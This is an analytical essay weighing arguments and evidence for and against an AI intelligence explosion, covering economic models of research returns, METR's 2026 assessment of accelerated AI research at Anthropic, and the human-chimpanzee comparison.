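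Chollet supports this with a small simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required. Researchers work one after another, and each takes the remaining discoveries that offer the most impact for the effort. The first achieves 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. The decline is gentler than the exponential one he describes, since the third researcher does nearly as well as the second. The totals rise roughly with the square root of effort, which would put the returns to research at about one half. A loop with those returns would slow down. But the result comes from the distribution of impact and effort that Chollet chose, and he says that he chose it for lack of data.

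His claim about real science is compatible with decades of progress in a single year, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. By his figures, the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, while progress stayed linear. If that is exactly right, and progress depends only on the total effort so far, then each tenfold increase in total effort produces fifty years of progress. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort a thousandfold, the first year would bring about 84 years of progress at the old pace, and the second about 15. The acceleration wouldn't last, and even the initial burst assumes that laboratories and chips could keep up, which is doubtful.

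Yudkowsky responded to Chollet's 2017 essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Chollet had written that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor at each step. Yudkowsky answers that world output is a counterexample. He is right, though growth of a few per cent a year is far from an explosion. Yudkowsky also objects that calling any positive feedback "self-improvement" hides how much feedback loops differ in speed, since the neutron chain reaction in an atomic bomb is also such a loop.

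Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go. It started from the rules alone, played against itself, and in three days overtook human players, who had built up their knowledge over many centuries. So a closed feedback loop inside one machine can produce progress faster than one that runs through a whole civilisation. But a game of Go takes little computation and has a clear winner, and only some problems in AI research are like that. He largely agrees with Chollet that recent science has been slow and blames bureaucracy, but he gives no evidence that this is the cause.

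The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two. He agrees with Chollet that high intelligence alone has rarely changed history. But he thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to get further ones. For example, quantum physics led to better computers, which then helped physicists. He adds that simulating even average people, in larger numbers and at higher speed, would make discovery faster.

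At Intel, in science and in the army, people do an essential part of the work. If computers did half the work of designing a chip and became infinitely fast, the job would still take half as long as before. Engineers don't think faster when chips improve, and no company can double their number every few months. These institutions are good evidence about feedback loops that include people, but nobody has yet observed one that doesn't. A sceptic can fairly reply, as Vinding does, that once human effort no longer limits progress, hardware and energy soon will.

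### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad makes the most careful case against rapid growth. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may reach something like human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person through a sustained period of accelerating growth. In one model he cites, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

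Thorstad first argues that growth like that is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and showing that nothing forbids it isn't enough. This is fair, but weaker claims need less evidence. Three years of AI progress in one year is much less extraordinary than reaching infinity in eighteen months. Thorstad himself sets aside weaker economic claims about AI as contentious but worth taking seriously.

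Next he compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He says machines would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for any researcher to make. That's true, but machines that make discoveries could also pay for more machines. The chip figures show that this can be enough to keep progress going, while the drug figures suggest that it sometimes isn't. The sceptic's argument therefore depends on AI research being more like drug research than chip research.

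His third reason is bottlenecks. If one tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. He adds that search methods and neural networks may already be close to the best possible, and that mines, factories and power plants won't become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The arithmetic is correct, but a tenfold speed-up would be an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense of a decade's progress in a year. To keep the speed-up below threefold, more than a third of the work would have to be impossible to accelerate.

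Thorstad then discusses physical constraints, again using Moore's law as the example. Densely packed chips overheat, a new chip plant costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are about ten atoms across. These limits are real, but they don't prevent software from improving.

Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each, performance improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially. The number of transistors rose by a factor of 33 million, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

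The gains look linear partly because the Elo scale is logarithmic. But even if they really are linear, a program that gains 50 Elo points a year would gain 500 if AI made the research behind it ten times as fast. Progress would still be linear, but ten years of it would happen in one. This last argument therefore counts much more against machines a thousand times as intelligent as people, though it is unclear what that would mean, than against a sudden change of pace.

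Thorstad doesn't say that an explosion is physically impossible. He says that its defenders owe strong arguments and haven't supplied them.

### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for technological jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600, had been rising by 2 a year, and reached 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, that rise of 200 would have taken 100 years, so the record arrived 95 years early.

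Ten events clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend, and about a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. These jumps occurred at an average rate of about one in a thousand per trend per year over all the years studied. Even that rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It found no jump of even ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in the results of AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012. On this evidence, a jump in any given trend is unlikely.

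The jumps that did occur tend to have understandable causes. Over a thousand years, explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT because they drew on a different force of nature. Aeroplanes improved gradually for sixteen years before they could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic without stopping. Until then, ships held the record for the fastest crossing and raised it only slowly. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, roughly quadrupled the record speed. Progress in AI research could jump in a similar way if automating most of the work gives only modest gains until AI can do all of it.

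An intelligence explosion would be a change in the *rate* of progress, though not necessarily a jump from one system to the next. AI Impacts also recorded a few changes of rate. The highest temperature at which a material could superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After the discovery of a new family of materials in 1986 and 1987, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year, about fourteen times as fast. Physicists had thought the leading theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, but one of the new materials superconducted at over 90. The airspeed record went from rising by 16 miles an hour a year to rising by 129. These cases show that progress can speed up roughly tenfold, but the measures are narrow and were chosen partly because they looked dramatic, and none of the changes came from a feedback loop.

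### What a forecaster would have said in 1700

The simplest historical argument against an intelligence explosion is that nothing like one has ever happened. We can test this reasoning on the Industrial Revolution.

A forecaster in 1700 who used the previous thousand years or so as a reference class, the set of past cases from which to predict the next, would have underestimated later population growth. In Kremer's figures, world population grew by about 0.1 per cent a year between 600 and 1700, and the fastest growth in any period up to then was 0.25 per cent, in the sixteenth century. The forecaster would naturally have concluded that growth above, say, half a per cent doesn't happen. Growth exceeded 0.25 per cent in all thirteen later periods in the table, and in the 1960s it was eight times that rate. The early figures are rough, but no plausible correction could change this contrast,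 because growth of 2 per cent a year for a thousand years would multiply a population about 400 million times.

Assuming that growth will keep accelerating is no more reliable. A forecaster in 1960 who expected growth to keep speeding up because it always eventually had would have been wrong within about a decade.

The Industrial Revolution also took generations, so it doesn't directly support an explosion that takes months. But it does show that something can happen even if it has never happened before. The rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating chances from a short record. If something has happened in none of the last ten centuries, and we know nothing else, the rule puts its chance in the next century at 1 in 12, which is a reasonable starting estimate.

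How far a forecast should depart from the historical record depends on whether anyone can identify a mechanism for a break from it. In 1938, nothing in a thousand years of gunpowder and dynamite suggested that a weapon thousands of times as strong was possible. Then chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and within months physicists could estimate the energy of a chain reaction. Their calculations were a much better guide than the history of explosives. For AI, the proposed mechanism is that AI systems do research that improves AI systems, and its effect depends on the returns to that research. Current estimates of those returns allow for a feedback loop that either speeds up or slows down, and measurements of AI research itself will narrow them more than any amount of economic history.

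## What measurements of AI research show

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does and how quickly their models improve. These figures are the most direct evidence available about an intelligence explosion, but people often cite them for claims they don't support. AI can do more of the research without speeding up progress, if the extra work has little value or only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Progress can also speed up once, for example because of a better training method, and then continue at the new pace, whereas an explosion requires each speed-up to cause the next.

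As of December 2026, there is strong evidence that AI does much more of the work of AI research than it did two years earlier, and fairly good evidence that progress at one leading company has roughly doubled in speed. There is very little public evidence on whether this speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

### When a software loop speeds up

Most estimates rely on the model of research that Ord starts from, in which crowding and harder ideas hold progress back. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in the 1990s. For AI software it is

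growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

where A is the efficiency of the software, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures crowding. If it is 0.75, twice as many researchers get 2^0.75, or about 1.68, times as much done. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, the same researchers' percentage rate of progress falls by a factor of 1.41 each time A doubles.

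Human researchers can keep progress steady only if their number grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Each doubling of R then supports λ/β doublings of A. This ratio, called the returns to research, is 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, in the example.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who get 1.68 times as much done. Further gains are 1.41 times as hard, so progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.19 and the next doubling takes 84 per cent as long. If β is 1 instead of 0.5, the returns are 0.75. Each doubling then makes further gains twice as hard, which outweighs the extra research, and the next doubling takes 19 per cent longer.

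| Doubling of software efficiency | Returns of 1.5 | Returns of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 5.0 months | 7.1 months |
| 3rd | 4.2 months | 8.5 months |
| 4th | 3.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 5th | 3.0 months | 12.0 months |
| First ten together | 31 months | 148 months |

Both loops start at the same pace, but the one with returns of 1.5 becomes a thousand times as efficient in about two and a half years, while the other takes more than twelve. A loop speeds up whenever λ is larger than β.

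The model represents better AI only as a larger number of AIs, so it leaves out any gain from smarter researchers. It also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, that need has an effect similar to lowering λ.

Estimating the returns requires the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. Suppose efficiency rises fourfold a year, which is two doublings. If effort doubles every year, the returns are 2. If it triples, they are about 1.3, and if it rises fivefold, about 0.9. It's hard to say which is right, because the compute that companies use for experiments has grown faster than their staff, and nobody knows how to combine the two into one measure.

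Eth and Davidson concluded in 2025 that the returns could well be above one. Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which shows how uncertain the value remains given the data. With λ at 0.75, each doubling would take more than twice as long as the last if the returns were 0.4, and about 69 per cent as long if they were 3.6.

### How much of the research AI does

By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool in February 2025. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* adds that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

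The share is much lower for research as a whole. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The company proposed this measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* so that outsiders can track how far AI, rather than people, is building the next AI. That June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

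Anthropic itself warns that the eightfold increase in lines of code overstates the gain in productivity, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. A post on Redwood Research's blog includes a guess that engineers whose AI writes 90 per cent of their code are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. One commenter on the same blog objected to the idea of a share of work done by AI, since a company that has AI takes on different work. If an engineer asks Claude for ten charts that nobody would have made by hand, AI's share of the work goes up, but the research may go no faster.

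Still, Thomas Kwa of METR has pointed out that if the rest of an engineer's job were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only so far. For example, if thinking, meetings and waiting for results used to take half the day, and every piece of code needed its share of them, even instant coding would only double output. Since output rose eightfold, either much of the new code is worth little or engineers can replace some of their other work with more code, by trying ten versions of an idea instead of working out in advance which is best. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept the modelling behind this argument.

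Asking staff how much faster they work is not much better. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the company's survey of its own employees was weak evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had actually made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

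### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

Measuring what research produces is a better way to find out whether it has sped up. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it.

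METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The published part of the case depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Using models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

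Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR could date a model from the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, even if the company never released it, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress made one jump and otherwise kept to its old rate, though he concedes that a sceptic could argue this from the public models alone.

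METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

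An earlier acceleration shows why the 80 per cent matters. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI was doing little AI research then, so a new training method can nearly double the pace, and the rate alone can't show that AI caused the latest speed-up. However, METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the recent speed-up comes on top of the earlier one.

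### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it split its compute between improving abilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion.

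Outsiders can judge the benchmark trend for themselves, which is suggestive but not decisive on its own. They have to trust METR on the rest, including the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR had no obvious motive to exaggerate, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. But it acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

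The redactions matter most for the question of an explosion, because working out the returns to research requires comparing estimates of algorithmic progress with the effort that went into it. Mowshowitz takes the assessment to mean that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

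Anthropic's own account changed over the autumn. Brinsa reports that in its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

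Anthropic's safety rules also contain a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The cause is plausibly AI's automation of research, not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

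In early November Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and on 10 November it announced in an amended filing that it had. It based that judgement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material, thinks the published findings already show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

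### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra also calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Suppose better software and more training compute each used to contribute half of the growth in effective compute. If training compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times as fast.

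The amount of labour needed to raise research output depends on how researchers and experiments combine. Cotra assumes that they matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, so output rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling output then requires four to nine times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she estimates that researchers now need a speed-up of around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

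The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker than it looks, because the ten depends on the assumed elasticity and the twelve is the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. If the elasticity were 0.5, research output on fixed compute could at most double, so software progress could hardly have tripled. If Cotra's estimate for software is right, then extra thinking replaces experiments better than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or AI has made each experiment more informative, or Anthropic has given its researchers much more compute. Either of the first two explanations would weaken the case that a shortage of compute will stop an explosion.

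### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A doubled pace of progress is well short of an intelligence explosion. The modest threshold in Davidson and Houlden's simulation was more than three years of progress in one year, and Anthropic has managed about two. Whether an explosion follows depends on how the pace changes from here.

The published estimate compares the average rate of progress before October 2025 with the average rate since, so it is consistent with a speed-up that fades, holds steady or compounds. Suppose that AI help doubled the pace this year. If that boost happens only once and fades as ideas get harder to find, next year's pace might be 1.5 times the old one. If AI keeps improving just fast enough to offset the difficulty, the pace stays at double the old one. If the speed-up compounds, the pace might be four times the old one next year and eight times the year after. Over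 three years, these cases could give fewer than five, exactly six, or fourteen years of progress at the old rate.

Cotra's point about easy ideas gives some support to the idea of feedback. A fixed amount of AI help would speed up progress for a while and then lose its effect. If the pace has stayed high for a year, the help has probably been growing. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on the share of research led by AI. If that trend continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

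But AI help can grow for reasons that have little to do with a software loop. Anthropic's training compute was still growing during the year METR studied, even if it grew no faster than before. Each new model may help researchers more than the last partly because the company trained it on more chips. The returns to research in the Jones model describe what would happen with chips held fixed, and nobody has published a measurement of that. Ord's objection that a limited range of data can't determine the whole curve applies here too.

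### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, who earlier argued from computational complexity, now argues from data about AI progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he calculates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects extremely rapid progress compared with almost any other technology.

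Suppose a loop needs to return one unit of further improvement for every unit that goes in. A loop five to ten times too weak returns only 0.1 to 0.2 units. An initial gain of 10 per cent then leads to a further gain of 1 to 2 per cent, the next gain is a tenth to a fifth of that, and so on, for a total of between 11 and 12.5 per cent. AI would contribute to its own improvement in every round, but the total would be only slightly larger than the initial gain. If Naam's measure were the same as returns to research, his estimate would be far below the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range.

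He argues that measured progress on real research tasks falls short of what benchmarks and popular forecasts suggest, and that impressive gains in AI systems' inputs and scores bring sharply diminishing benefits. Progress already takes exponentially more resources to sustain, and better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace. He also cites OpenAI data as a sign that the feedback loop is weak.

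Better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace of progress, so AI could write most of a company's code without speeding it up. In the Jones model, ideas get harder to find, so a company that can't hire quickly enough would slow down, and AI labour might only offset that slowdown.

Later evidence has weakened another part of the argument. Naam wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, and six weeks later METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. This would have been hard to see from released models alone. METR's finding doesn't refute his estimate, because a doubling isn't runaway acceleration, but it means his data left out the part of the industry where the feedback loop is probably strongest.

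It's also hard to infer the strength of a fully automated loop from one in which people still do essential work. As with chip design at Intel, the human share of the work limits the speed-up, and that limit disappears when AI takes over that share. The loop could therefore strengthen abruptly near full automation, even if it had looked weak for years. Naam considers full automation, and he may be right that diminishing returns would still hold the loop back, but data from 2026 can't show that directly.

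The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, remains agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he calls for better data.

### Losses at each step

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about how companies train language models, expects the loop to weaken for more practical reasons. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) identifies three assumptions behind an explosion: models can keep improving themselves, each model brings bigger improvements than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three. As a company applies more agents and compute to a problem, more of the agents' work is repetitive or wasted. He therefore expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

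Lambert's main example is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are already good at lowering a model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent that improves one number at a time may miss this difficulty completely.

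Lambert gives good reasons to expect these losses but doesn't estimate their size, and whether the loop slows down depends on how large they are. Suppose the returns to research would be 1.5 without any friction. If friction reduces them by a fifth, they fall to 1.2 and the loop still speeds up. If it reduces them by two fifths, they fall to 0.9 and the loop slows down.

A straight trend line is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it can get steeper. METR's finding amounts to the slope nearly doubling. In March 2026, before that finding, Lambert already expected a year or more of rapid progress.

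### Whether AI research has measurable goals

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with Lambert about how narrow the automatable part of research is. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that current systems are worse than people at almost everything. But he argues that they become very strong in fields where a computer can check the results, such as mathematics, and that AI research is one of these fields. Once AI can do AI research, he expects one year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-6.

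Test loss is his first example of a checkable goal. He adds others that don't depend on any particular design, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He also argues that better learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at producing text and images. An improvement that AI finds by pursuing one measure may therefore improve results on many others.

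Cindy Wu objects that choosing the measure is most of the work. Researchers have to turn vague ideas of ability into something that a computer can score and a system can't cheat, and they need suitable data and training environments. Patel cites in reply a study he commissioned, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without being experts in anything else.

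This partly answers the objection, because it suggests that the work on data is ordinary AI research, which AI might take over. But it doesn't show that AI can tell which measures are worth pursuing. Patel's study also covers only the first stage of training, while the difficulties Lambert describes arise mostly in the later ones. Some of Patel's measures are also slow to use. He proposes testing whether an AI trained only on texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity, but each attempt would require training a new model from scratch.

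If Patel is right about the goals, full automation becomes more likely, but the returns to research could still be below one. AlphaGo Zero had a perfect measure of success, yet its improvement slowed in the weeks after it passed the best human players. Playing against itself made the program a better player, but its learning method, which people had designed, stayed the same. AI that does AI research could change the method too, but no one has yet measured how much each change would help to find the next.

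## The comparison between humans and chimpanzees

The data from AI companies come from research in which people still do essential work, so they can't directly show what happens once smarter minds start designing even smarter ones. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion therefore point to human evolution, in which minds did change. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor and have similar brains, but only humans have landed on the Moon.

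Yudkowsky has made a detailed argument from this comparison, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated recently, by the standards of evolution.
2. Their brains differ only modestly in size and design.
3. Their power over the world differs enormously.
4. So a modest change in a mind can have an abrupt and very large effect.
5. Machines could undergo a change like this, and engineers work much faster than natural selection.

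People use the comparison to support three conclusions. The first is that small changes in a mind can have very large effects, and the evidence for this is good. The second is that such a jump is likely as people build better AI, but the evidence for this is weak. The third is that each gain would help produce further gains, as an intelligence explosion requires, and the evidence for this is almost entirely indirect.

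### How different the brains are

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) dates the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to about 6 million years ago. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, so the two lineages have been separate for only about the last 1 per cent of that time.

The claim that the brains differ modestly also holds up well for anything that anatomists can count.

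| | Human | Chimpanzee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | about 1,350 cm³ | about 390 cm³ | 3.5 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 28 billion | 3.1 |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 8 billion | 2.0 |
| Prefrontal share of the neocortex | nearly 30% | 17% | about 1.7 |

The volumes are typical textbook values. The total neuron counts come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, and the prefrontal shares from *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex*. The human cortical figure comes from *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and the chimpanzee cortical figure from *The elephant brain in numbers*. The chimpanzee neuron counts are estimates.

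In each of three studies, some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. The twofold gap between the average human and the average chimpanzee is therefore no larger than the gap between some pairs of people, though part of the variation among people may be measurement error.

*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and that only the number itself is remarkable. Small genetic changes may have been enough to produce that number. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* cites measurements in laboratory-grown tissue, where one phase in the division of the cells that produce neurons lasted 17.5 hours in human tissue and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee tissue.

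Yudkowsky thinks that better algorithms account for most of the difference in ability. He argues that if a chimpanzee-like brain had only needed to grow fourfold, evolution would have produced human intelligence much sooner, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. But nobody can yet count differences between algorithms the way anatomists count neurons. The anatomical differences can fairly be called "modest", but it is an assumption that the differences in how the circuits work are modest too.

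### What apes and young children can do

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, they should do better on every kind of mental task. Herrmann and colleagues tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. Each participant did 16 tasks, ten about the physical world and six about other individuals. The tasks took three to five hours in total.

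| Average percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Remembering where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Comparing quantities after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Locating a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
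| Following a cue to a hidden reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Recognising what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on tasks about the physical world, but the children scored about twice as high on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children then use these skills to acquire everything else. They also raise the possibility that humans are better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Consistent with this, the children did better than both kinds of ape on three of the four tasks about causes.

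The social result depends heavily on copying, which makes up a third of the social score and is based on three trials per participant. Without it, the children's average would be about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees' about 49 per cent, a gap roughly half the size of the original.

Later work supports some of this. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) describes another study that retested some of its chimpanzees on 13 of the tasks after two years and found their performance fairly stable. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* cites similar results for bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relatives.

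But the test may be too crude to measure general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on it as the apes. A macaque has about 6 billion neurons, less than a quarter of a chimpanzee's total. Ravens, with far smaller brains, also matched the apes. If the test can't distinguish ravens from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and children is weak evidence that their general intelligence is the same.

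*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) disputes the social result instead. It examines nine comparisons of apes and children, including Herrmann's, and finds that in every one the two groups differed in more than species. Herrmann's children lived in families and saw people point at things every day, while the apes lived in sanctuaries. The apes were 3 to 21 years old and sat in cages, although the children also sat behind a plastic window. In an older study, the two apes that people had raised from an early age understood pointing about as well as the children did. Leavens and colleagues think a later experiment by Russell and colleagues refutes Herrmann's conclusion.

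Two apes are a very small sample, and not every difference in upbringing matters. Schubiger and colleagues report that chimpanzees raised by their mothers did no better on the test than those raised in a nursery. But if Leavens and colleagues are even partly right, the scores overstate the inborn difference in social skill, because upbringing explains part of the gap.

The experiments make it harder to attribute all of humanity's power to a general increase in problem-solving ability. They don't show that adult chimpanzees are as clever as adult humans, because a child of two and a half still has most of its development ahead.

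### Where human power comes from

The philosopher Vinding notes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that humanity uses hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year. The total is now about 600 quintillion, or roughly 2,300 watts per person, on top of the 100 watts that a body gets from food. There are perhaps 250,000 wild chimpanzees, and each uses only the energy in its food. By this crude measure, humanity has about a million times as much power as all of them together. Energy use per individual accounts for only a factor of about 30 of this difference, and the larger human population accounts for the remaining factor of more than 30,000.

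Yudkowsky accepts that this complicates the argument. The more of the gap we attribute to one cause, whether population size, writing and other ways of sharing knowledge, or better brains, the less is left for the others. But the causes also depend on one another. He suggests that even if a device could transfer skills directly between chimpanzees, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. A better brain was therefore necessary for human power, but not sufficient.

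Our species is about 300,000 years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. For 96 per cent of that time, people with brains like ours lived in small groups of hunters and gatherers, and by the end there were only a few million of them. Vinding infers that the largest gain in human abilities came through culture, between early humans and modern ones, and not when the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. Early humans presumably had much the same capacity to learn physics as we do, but had nobody to teach them.

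The change was therefore abrupt only on an evolutionary scale. Culture had to grow at the speed of human learning, with a new generation only every 25 years or so. Machines needn't wait that long, but the comparison doesn't show how long they would need. About 480 human generations have passed since farming began. If each corresponded to a month of AI development, the same process would take forty years, and if each corresponded to a day, it would take sixteen months. AI also starts with the knowledge that people have already written down, so it may not have to repeat the process at all.

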